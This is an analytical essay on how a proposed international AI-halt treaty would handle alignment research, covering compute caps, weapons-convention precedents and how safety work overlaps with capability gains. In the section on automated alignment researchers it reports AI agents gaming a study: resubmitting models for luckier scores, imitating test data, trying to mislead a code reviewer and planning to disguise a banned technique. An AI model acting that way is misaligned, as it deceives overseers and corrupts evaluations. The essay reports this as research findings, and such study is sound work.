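None of the November draft's fifteen articles expressly exempts alignment research. The closest provision is Article IV, which lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. These exceptions can cover training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft has nearly the same list.

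Article XIII lets the technical body do some safety work of its own by testing models trained within the limits. The commentary suggests that it might look for unexpected behaviour, but the article's purpose is to determine whether the thresholds need to change. The technical body would also lead research under Article VII on better ways to monitor chips, which would help enforce the halt but do little to solve alignment.

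Most alignment research would be lawful because Article VIII does not restrict it. A team that studied why a model lies to its users, and found nothing that made models more capable, would need no exemption. The draft restricts research based on its likely effect, much as the new American policy on dangerous pathogens does, whereas the CWC permits a chemical based on its purpose and whether the amount is consistent with that purpose.

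The draft does not accept purpose as a defence for unauthorised training above the limits. Under Article II, anyone who breaks them without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", even if the training was for an alignment experiment. Under such a rule, a programme like Biopreparat could not have used a claimed peaceful purpose as cover, and inspectors do not have to determine intent. But the rule also treats an honest alignment laboratory the same as one racing to build superintelligence.

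Alignment researchers whose work affects AI capabilities would depend on that work being classed as controlled rather than prohibited. The draft leaves the distinction to a division of the technical body, made up of representatives from the member states, and gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions. Article IX requires each member to set up a secure way to report and contain prohibited improvements that researchers discover by accident. Publishing or teaching a prohibited method would breach Article VIII, however useful the method was for alignment.

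### Could the halt ever end?

An example shows whether the draft would let alignment research mature enough to end the halt. A laboratory in Varnia, the invented country used earlier, has a new way of training models to report their mistakes.

It begins with runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which need no approval. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so the laboratory could train an existing model of 70 billion weights on about 24 billion fragments before reaching the threshold. Many experiments that adjust a model's behaviour would stay below it.

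If the method works, the laboratory will want to try it at a larger scale. Because the method is new, it isn't on the list of approved techniques, and inspectors are supposed to treat an unlisted method in a medium-sized run as evidence that somebody has done restricted research. The laboratory would first have to persuade the technical body to add the method, and either the United States or China could block the addition. The run itself would then need approval from both countries' inspectors, after the technical body had received access to the code and data.

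The last step, testing whether the method works on much more capable models, is the hardest. It might work on today's models but fail on those, which is what Scher and colleagues fear about alignment methods in general. Testing this would require training a more capable model. The exception for safety evaluations might allow that, but an evaluation normally tests a model that already exists. Training a new one because it may turn out to be dangerous stretches the usual meaning of "evaluation", and a director-general would struggle to call the activity safe. MIRI's 2026 summary describes the exception as covering "narrow safety or medical purposes", which suggests it is even more limited.

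Researchers could keep studying old models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the strict threshold by mid-2025, and owners could keep running them in monitored facilities. Years of work on those models might well produce the record of solved problems that the paper gives as one condition for lifting the restrictions.

A second condition is a consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence. This is much harder to meet, because the halt would stop anyone from building the systems needed to test those methods. Researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems or find a theory good enough to replace the missing experiments.

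The paper offers a partial answer by also listing a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions. Such a project could presumably raise capability in small, supervised steps. But no article sets one up, and Article I forbids members to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. The United States and China would probably have to amend the agreement before the project could begin.

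Research under the draft could probably produce enough evidence to justify a cautious joint project, but not enough to show that superintelligence would be safe. The drafters might reply that this is the right order, because they think the halt may need to last for decades and would rather have slow alignment research than let every laboratory use it to justify training dangerous models. That is reasonable, but it leaves the most important experiments to an agreement that nobody has drafted.

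The exit conditions also appear only in the paper's explanation, not in the treaty itself, and Scher and colleagues call the details open to debate. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, so ending the halt would take an amendment. The Executive Council must approve amendments by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. A government that expected to lose the race after the halt could block the amendment however good the alignment research was. Its rival could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters.

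### The precedents behind the research ban

Scher and colleagues list historical precedents for every article. For Article VIII they begin with the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, a rule known as "born secret". They add:

- export controls, including the rules that limited the spread of cryptography until 1996
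- a 1951 law that lets the American government keep an invention secret and forbid its inventor to use it
- the Allied effort to capture German nuclear scientists, and the American programme that hired German rocket engineers
- the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on gene-splicing experiments.

The drafters borrow the CWC's procedures for settling disputes and cite the BWC's review conferences. But they take nothing from either treaty, including its protective-purpose clauses, on how to permit research that resembles the banned activity.

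The choice of precedents may explain the gap. Atomic secrecy and export control mostly restrict who may have dangerous knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act, American research on nuclear weapons continued within a circle of scientists that the government controlled. A treaty that forbids everyone to build something has no such circle, so it needs a rule about which work may continue, which is why both weapons conventions include one. Asilomar is a closer fit, because the biologists there forbade certain especially dangerous experiments and set guidelines for the rest. But they were restraining themselves and did not have to deal with rival governments that might cheat.

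MIRI's draft treaty bases its challenge inspections on those in the CWC but makes them easier to block. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 members of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of one of its own laboratories that was passing off capability work as alignment research.

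American law is a further obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the classification of AI research a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government would suppress speech before publication. American courts rarely allow this. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, a cap on training would be easier to defend in American courts than a ban on publishing methods, and alignment researchers, who share much of their work as papers, would have a good claim to protection. Courts have never clearly tested the born-secret rule. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, before the Supreme Court could rule.

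### What MIRI has left open

Soon after the November paper came out, a reader summed up Article VIII as a committee that decides what counts as research on general AI and bans it. He worried that the committee would face heavy pressure to loosen the rules and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it had not. He suggested tests that might help, such as banning any system that would still work if other researchers copied it into a new field.

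Scher answered publicly that the team did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII, and that he might well spend a couple of months on them. The article's wording is therefore weak evidence of what MIRI would finally want for alignment research. The omission of an exemption may be a decision, an oversight, or a question put off.

Scher returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which presents early work on how governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden research. He argues that a lasting halt would have to cover data as well as computing and algorithms, since progress in any one of them could cancel limits on the others. Restrictions on data could also affect alignment research, because researchers often change a model's behaviour by changing its training data.

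MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the thresholds and the two classes of restricted research. It mentions no exemption for alignment research, though it ends with the hope that the agreement will give the world time for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds".

### Proposals that leave research free or give it to one institute

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), avoids the problem by restricting compute rather than ideas. It would ban AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. It defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not restrict it. Instead, members would meet at least once a year to review the cap and lower it as algorithms improved. Alignment researchers working below the cap would need no exemption, so no official would have to decide whether their work counted as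 alignment.

If research stays unrestricted, the cap has to keep falling. At the threefold yearly rate of improvement, it would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a little over six years to hold capability steady. The sixteen-chip cluster that needs two years to reach MIRI's upper limit could reach the new one in less than a day. Governments would then have to monitor many small laboratories, and alignment researchers would be limited to smaller experiments each year.

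Miotti proposes an international agency that would study how to control more powerful systems. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Unlike MIRI's draft, this treaty text includes a way to end the moratorium. But members would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency, so the moratorium could take effect years before anyone was allowed to do the research that might end it. The agency would also judge its own results, much as CIA and Pentagon lawyers cleared their own agencies' biodefence projects.

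Other proposals would also exempt an international research institute from the limits on everyone else. A 2025 review by the Existential Risk Observatory lists four, including a plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium and a draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Such an exemption resembles the CWC's provision for a single small-scale facility. Inspectors can check where the work takes place instead of judging the purpose of every project in the world.

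The comparison has limits. Each CWC member may run its own small facility, where it makes far too little for a war. A single AI institute could build a system that is dangerous by itself, and its members would have to share control of the most powerful AI in existence. They might also suspect one another of taking its methods home.

The Observatory does not propose such an exemption. Its plan would have national AI safety institutes audit any model above a computing threshold and let them pause its development if they judged the risk unacceptable. Because the plan has no standing ban on research, alignment work needs less protection. During a pause, however, researchers would need the institutes' permission to repair a model by training it further.

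### The case against any such treaty

Some critics reject the treaty itself, so they see no need for an exemption. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that people disagree about what an "aligned" model is even within one country, so governments with different political systems have little hope of agreeing.

This objection conflates whether a model pursues the aims its developers gave it with what those aims should be. Researchers can study the first question without agreeing on the second. A Chinese and an American laboratory could use the same test for hidden goals in models that answer political questions very differently. But the objection does expose a problem for an exemption. If alignment means obedience to the developer, a government that trained a model to censor its citizens more reliably could call the work alignment research with some justification.

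McBride and Thierer also doubt that anyone would grant inspectors the access they need. Checking compliance could require a close look at models, data and private code, and they note that companies had already refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access. MIRI's draft would give inspectors much of this access, including all the code for every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. It forbids them to carry data away, but they could still remember ideas they saw. An alignment laboratory might be especially reluctant to admit inspectors, since its records would show how to make its own country's models misbehave. In 2001 the United States raised much the same objection to inspections of its biodefence laboratories.

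They also predict that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", which would use American restraint to catch up. The history of the weapons conventions supports this worry, though "never" is too strong. The Soviet Union ignored the BWC, but Russia destroyed its declared stocks under the CWC, although it seems to have kept Novichok. A treaty can reduce a government's stocks even if the government cheats. That may not be enough for superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues think that building it even once, anywhere, would be a catastrophe.

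McBride and Thierer expect advanced training to become affordable for more countries and companies, and infer that limits will fail. Scher and colleagues see a similar trend but want to restrict algorithms before it goes further. The two sides disagree about whether winning the race would make a country safe. McBride and Thierer treat AI as a source of national power, so they want the United States to stay ahead. MIRI fears that nobody will be able to control the winning system, in which case being first would not protect the country that built it.

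## Alignment research that also raises capability

Officials applying MIRI's draft would have to decide whether a piece of alignment research also brings superintelligence closer. The answer differs greatly among training on feedback, interpretability, deliberately misaligned models, and AI agents that do alignment research.

### Feedback training and interpretability

Feedback training began as an alignment method. The original form is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the main model to give answers that the second one rates highly. In later versions an AI does the comparing. Researchers wanted to teach goals that nobody can write down exactly, but the method also made chat models far more useful, because people prefer answers that do what they asked. In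 *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 against the charge that it had done more harm than good. One reader replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT did as much for capability as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. According to another comment, the team behind ChatGPT would have found RLHF, or something equally good, without the alignment researchers. That may be true, but it would be a poor defence under a treaty, which would forbid the other team's work too.

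Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model while it runs to learn how it reaches its answers. A developer who could do this reliably might catch a model that sounds honest while planning something else, and could also use the knowledge to train a better model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers could check a model periodically during training, intervene if a dangerous ability is forming, and test afterwards that it has not come back. A developer could use the same measurements to encourage an ability it wanted. But the review found no published system that does all of this at scale.

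*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability to characterise training data and shape what a model learns from it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models built from the start around concepts that people can understand. Across a thousandfold range of compute, this design reduced performance by a small, constant amount. The paper suggests that developers could reward such a model for the concepts it uses to decide, as well as for its answers. This might stop the model from reaching good answers for bad reasons, and might also improve its reasoning.

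None of this is a measured capability gain, and interpretability tools are still weak. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four interpretability techniques on 61 models with known quirks. The techniques had limited success and often needed extra help, such as a reference model for comparison. An official who restricted interpretability research now would be acting on the plausible possibility that it will raise capability, whereas feedback training has already changed the industry.

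### Models made misaligned on purpose

Those 61 models were model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for models that researchers deliberately train to behave oddly or badly. They are alignment's version of threat characterisation. Because the researchers know which behaviour they trained into a model, they can test whether a detection method finds it or a repair removes it.

This work probably has the smallest capability effect of the four, because training a small model to flatter its users does not make it more capable. The more obvious risk is that somebody copies the method. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani studied consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way when irrelevant details of a request change. They report that it suppressed reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task) but strengthened sycophancy (telling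 users what they want to hear). Someone could use this effect to make bad behaviour harder to remove. Africa and Mani judge the risk modest, because an attacker would first have to train the model on misaligned data.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment papers should routinely include a short assessment of this kind, because some methods for controlling a model's behaviour also make the model more useful to a malicious owner. The assessments would take little effort, but researchers would be judging their own work, as the American agencies did with their biodefence projects.

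The capability effect could grow if researchers demand more realistic models. The study of 61 models found that how easily the tools detected equally strong quirks depended greatly on how researchers produced the training data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes checking that a model's reasoning and internal activity look natural. To get a realistic example of a model that deceives its developers for months, somebody would have to build one capable of doing that.

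### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

AI agents can now carry out some alignment research with little supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced several safety failures, including sycophancy and political bias. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether models that help build their successors could also speed up alignment research. The agents in that study worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers.

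A broader study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models of about two to seven billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, power seeking, leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

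For each fault, four agents wrote a survey of earlier research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each picked a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip. It then posted its score for the others to read and tried again. Another copy of Claude checked the code before each run and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used material from the tests.

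Each method was scored on the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model was honest in 60 per cent of cases and a method raised this to 90, the method scored 75 per cent. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, scores of 90 and 10 per cent gave a combined score of 30 per cent, compared with 50 for an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

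For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further trials worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost all the faults in simulated conversations.

The human comparison involved 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the people closed 20 per cent. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

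Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. Only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Their figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The cost difference is easier to interpret, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

A monitor that read the agents' reasoning after the runs confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer; some cases fell into more than one category. One agent planned to put a banned technique into its data and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its fault,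 and the researchers excluded all the cheating attempts from the reported results.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but could not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of the ten faults, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

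All these results concern faults that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs persist through extensive further training on other tasks. Much alignment research has no reliable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), worry that agents will produce convincing work on such problems that contains errors neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned, even if no agent had meant to deceive them. The August study used problems where this danger is small, so its success is weak evidence about harder problems.

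### Could the same agents do capability research?

The agents' routine of proposing a change, training a model, reading the score and trying again would work just as well if the score measured programming skill. *PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on raising capability, giving each one a base model, a benchmark, limited computing power and a free choice of method. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the official versions, which human teams had trained to follow instructions. On some narrow tasks with clear scoring, the agents beat the human teams.

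Those figures date from March. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several groups have since built systems that do better on the same benchmark. It also describes a way to generate practice tasks for training agents specifically for this work. Agents can therefore already do some capability research, and the August study's equipment would need little more than a different set of tests to be used for it.

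Alignment and capability research also share techniques. When Chen's agents worked on power seeking, 95 per cent of their methods used preference optimisation, a form of feedback training that developers also use to make models more helpful. Chen and colleagues warn that automated alignment research may advance more slowly than capability research, because the harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, while feedback on capability is easier to get. An exemption for automated research could therefore help capability more than alignment unless someone controlled what the agents were trying to improve.

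Chip monitoring would not help much. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach the approval threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a half-hour run on one H200 uses about one five-thousandth of the threshold. If all 1,601 methods had used the same budget, the training would have totaled less than a third of the threshold, not counting the computing that ran the agents. A capability project of the same size would be equally hard to notice.

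The August study tested capability only to reject methods that reduced it. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of a set of maths questions correctly. A method that clearly lowered this to 50 per cent would fail, while one that raised it to 70 would pass. This makes sense for a company that wants safer models without losing customers. Tests under a treaty would also need to detect gains, including in areas beyond the study's three subjects of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

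### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure how far safety tests overlap with capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety advances. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted combination of its results on twelve ability tests. The weights were chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score accounted for about 71 per cent of it. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

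| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising work that people struggle to judge | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking play in text games | −49.9% |
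| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. The top four safety tests in the table therefore measured something very close to general ability, and a developer could improve its score on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues found that intuition predicted poorly which safety tests would correlate this strongly with general ability, and recommended reporting the correlation for every new one.

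The figures describe tests, though, and a treaty would have to judge research projects. A project could reduce sycophancy, where the correlation is negative, with a technique that also makes models more capable. Another could improve a model's score on a highly correlated test without improving its general ability. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, may isolate that quality when researchers compare methods on one model. Across different models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent.

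Later research confirms that some safety tests measure ability, but its results are less uniform. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 tests. Scores on tests of ethics and bias correlated more with scores on ability tests than with one another. Scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour also tracked ability closely, but more capable models did worse. Some of this is to be expected. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

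Desai and colleagues also found that a test's scoring format could matter more than its subject. Tests in which an AI grades free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever the tests were supposed to measure. A laboratory might therefore lower its measured overlap with capability by switching from multiple-choice questions to AI-graded essays, without changing its research.

The measured correlations also depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of how safely AI agents behave. Two of the tests appeared to conflict when seven models were compared, with a correlation of −64 per cent, but with 18 models the correlation was 2 per cent. More capable models were better at completing tasks but more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour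 was −44 per cent, but it weakened to −16 per cent when the researchers added more models, including newer ones.

Recent models do not automatically become safer as they become more capable. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points and lowered the score for avoiding harm by 0.09. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training made agents less vulnerable than general improvement would have predicted. Safety progress is therefore distinct from capability progress, and an exemption could protect it, even if the tests measure it badly.

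*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an alignment fund that would support only projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a set level. Relying on evidence instead of labels is sensible, but a project's eligibility could depend on which models the assessors happened to test. Comparing the same model before and after the new training would measure the effect on capability more directly, though it would still miss an idea that barely improves the tested model but greatly improves a larger one.

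### Does alignment research need frontier models?

An exemption would cover much less if alignment researchers could work on small or existing models. The argument that they need the most capable models, known as frontier models, is mainly that weaker models do not have some of the problems they need to study. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no tests because they are new in frontier models or seemed too minor in weaker ones. For example, researchers cannot learn how a model behaves after a week of unsupervised work by studying a small model that is unable to plan for that long. Deliberately misaligned models are only a partial substitute because the results depend so much on how researchers made them.

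Much useful work doesn't require this. *Pando* (2026) tests interpretability methods on 720 altered copies of a model with about two billion weights, chosen because it allowed quick experiments and already had good tools. Chen's agents also worked on small models, and their repairs carried over to larger ones. But even 4.7 times seven billion weights is only about 33 billion, and frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. The later trials on an early Opus 4.8 and on open models of up to 72 billion weights narrow that gap, but the agents worked on those models directly, so the trials provide little evidence about whether repairs carry over from small models.

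The study also relied on a frontier model to do the research, even when the model being repaired was small. This supports access to existing frontier models more than it supports training new ones. Because MIRI's draft lets existing models keep running, a halt today would leave researchers with strong AI assistants, much stronger than those they would have had after a halt in 2023. This is an argument against stopping too early. Scher and colleagues would answer that better assistants are also more dangerous if they are misaligned.

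Supporters of racing ahead go further and say that safety research advances only when capability does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) answers that a faster race leaves less time at each level of capability. If developers replace their models every six months instead of every twelve, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation and use it in their work. Competition also diverts people and computing power to capability work. And much safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, but the findings are of little use if nobody is willing to stop when the system is dangerous.

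This is a good argument for going slowly, but it does not fully support a halt, which gives researchers unlimited time with today's models and none with the next generation. Researchers would eventually need new frontier models, but probably not soon, because they could spend years on known faults, better tests and interpretability before the lack of a stronger model became their main obstacle.

### Why developers might mislabel capability work

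Developers already have reasons to describe capability work as safety, because doing so pleases regulators, customers and their own employees. Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind reporting one part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety result, although that part had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability and the test's designers had included it only for comparison. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

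A researcher who makes a model follow instructions better may sincerely think of the work as alignment, and be partly right. Even in defending RLHF, Christiano warned against vaguely associating progress on it with progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues are harsher about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. They say many of its methods are repackaged ways to raise scores on mathematics and question-answering.

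At present, a company that mislabels capability research as alignment research gains some undeserved credit. Under a treaty, it could gain permission to do research forbidden to its rivals, so the temptation would be much stronger. Scientists also learn to describe their work in whatever terms win support, as Ovchinnikov did when he promoted genetics to the Soviet leadership as a source of weapons. Governments might encourage the mislabelling if they feared that a rival's laboratories were doing the same.

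The kind of evidence a laboratory collects is one clue to whether it is doing alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that capability researchers try to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. A team that spends its time trying to break its own fix is therefore more likely to be doing alignment research than one that reports a higher average score and ignores the remaining failures, which is probably not doing much of it, whatever it calls the project. A laboratory determined to cheat could stage such tests, but they would take staff and computing power away from its capability work.

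Chen and colleagues caught their agents disguising banned plans because they could read the agents' written reasoning as well as their proposals. Inspectors at a company would see the proposals but have no such record of its managers' reasoning.

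## An alignment exemption built from the two conventions

A laboratory that wants to pass off capability work as alignment research can do so under almost any definition, so an exemption would need more than good wording. The CWC supplements its exemption for protective work with a quantity cap, approved sites, declarations, inspections, and procedures for updating the rules and settling disputes. Negotiators could adapt all of these to AI, though some would work much better than others.

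*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements, including both conventions. It concluded that inspection powers were vital to the OPCW and that the lack of verification undermined the BWC. The table compares the two exemptions piece by piece, with a possible rule for alignment research and the case that best supports it.

| Element | Chemical convention | Biological convention | Possible alignment rule | Supporting case |
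|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Directly related" to protection | "Protective", undefined | Directly related to alignment, with no listed capability gain likely | The dispute over sedatives |
| Quantity | One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals | No figure | A yearly computing budget | Cold War chemical stockpiles |
| Site | One main facility, a few smaller ones | No restriction | Registered laboratories and one national site | Project Bacchus |
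| Declaration | Binding forecast and report | Yearly return, no penalty for missing it | Registered plan and a log of every run | Missing BWC returns |
| Inspection | Routine visits | None | Resident auditors | Biopreparat |
| Updating | Formal change to the schedules | Consensus of the members | Immediate change that lapses unless confirmed | Novichok |
| Disputes | Inspection unless three-quarters of the council object | A meeting, or the Security Council | The chemical rule, with a shorter wait | Laboratories in Ukraine |

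### Purpose and likely effect

The opening clause might let a member permit restricted research if it is directly related to making AI systems pursue their developers' aims, or to detecting when they do not. The laboratory would have to show that this purpose justified the models, methods and computing it used. "Directly related" and the duty to justify both come from the CWC. A looser phrase such as "safety research" would invite a dispute like the one over "law enforcement".

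Feedback training would have passed a test of purpose alone, because its inventors sincerely meant it as alignment research. The clause therefore needs a second test based on likely results, like the one in the 2026 American policy on dangerous pathogens. This test could exclude projects with a substantial chance of greatly reducing the computing power needed for training, raising general capability above that of existing models, or making large-scale training possible outside monitored sites. Reviewers with no stake in the project would apply both tests, because lawyers at the CIA and the Pentagon readily approved their own agencies' work.

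The results test requires reviewers to predict what research will lead to. Biologists know roughly which changes make a pathogen more dangerous, but an AI reviewer in 2017 would have had to guess that a method for teaching hard-to-specify goals would make chatbots a mass product five years later. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

The exemption should not cover unauthorised training above the upper threshold, whatever its purpose, even alignment. MIRI's draft has the same limit. This limit should be written explicitly into the text, because American officials read a protective exception into the BWC's ban on delivery devices, although the ban contained none.

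### What a computing cap can stop

The one-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals works because defence needs far less nerve agent than war does. A cap on computing would work the same way for large models, since a laboratory limited to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a year could not train a frontier model, however it described the project.

Developing an algorithmic innovation takes much less computing than training a frontier model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much computing each took. Eighteen took less than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the 10<sup>22</sup> at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft. Another six also took less than 10<sup>22</sup>, and all 36 were below the draft's upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Barnett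 works for MIRI and helped write the draft, and the result suits his argument for restricting research as well as computing, but he gives his estimate for each innovation.

A limit on hardware helps a little. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, but most of these were ways to spread training over many chips, and one team used the equivalent of about 485 H100s. Of the 24 that fit under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, seven used more hardware than the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft lets anyone run unmonitored, fourteen used less, and Barnett has no hardware figure for the other three.

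Developing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, including the variants its inventors tested. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about 40 minutes. The training in Anthropic's August study of automated alignment research probably used more than 70 times as much compute. A compute cap low enough to prevent the transformer's development would have allowed only about 20 of that study's 1,601 attempts.

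Defenders need less nerve agent than the amount that is dangerous, so a cap can be set between the two amounts. But a dangerous algorithmic discovery can take less computing than alignment research needs, so a computing cap low enough to stop a discovery like the transformer would leave little room for alignment research.

The usual reply is that ideas must be proved at scale. Scher notes that people in the industry say many methods that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the size of the training run. Barnett's data give this some support. Seven of the eight innovations he dates to 2024 took more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

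But the teams may have used more computing because they had more. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and look for ideas that need less computing. His figures leave out failed experiments, so they understate how much computing innovation took. They also leave out post-training, which includes many alignment methods and where experiments have usually needed less computing.

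The need for scale still helps inspectors, because someone who finds a better algorithm on a few chips will usually want a large cluster to exploit it, and large clusters are hard to hide. Scher therefore puts a high value on reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. This review could prevent a new method from being used on most of the world's big clusters, though it would not prevent its discovery. It would miss a secret data centre, and it would fail completely if the new method needed only sixteen chips.

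A cap is therefore useful for limiting models, and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a year for each laboratory is a reasonable starting figure. Each laboratory should also have to justify the compute it requests, because even a small surplus could be enough for a breakthrough.

### Registered laboratories and a national site

Each country could register any number of laboratories for work within the cap and run one national site for work beyond it. The national site would host experiments on the strongest existing models, as well as projects that failed the results test but seemed worth the risk. Any team relying on the exemption would have to register, however little computing it used, just as the CWC makes no exception for small protective projects. Small projects can escape notice even within government, as Project Bacchus did when it went ahead without the White House's knowledge.

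Confining the work to approved sites achieves less for AI than for chemicals. Nerve agent has to be physically carried out of a plant, but a researcher can learn something at a registered site and try it elsewhere the same day. Eight H100s would be enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

A country with several AI companies would also have to decide who ran its national site. If the American government gave the site to one company, that company could lawfully run experiments forbidden to its rivals. A government laboratory that admitted teams from every company would be fairer, and would resemble the arrangement that lets universities get nerve agent from a state plant. But the companies would have to show their methods to a host they did not control.

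### Plans, logs and resident auditors

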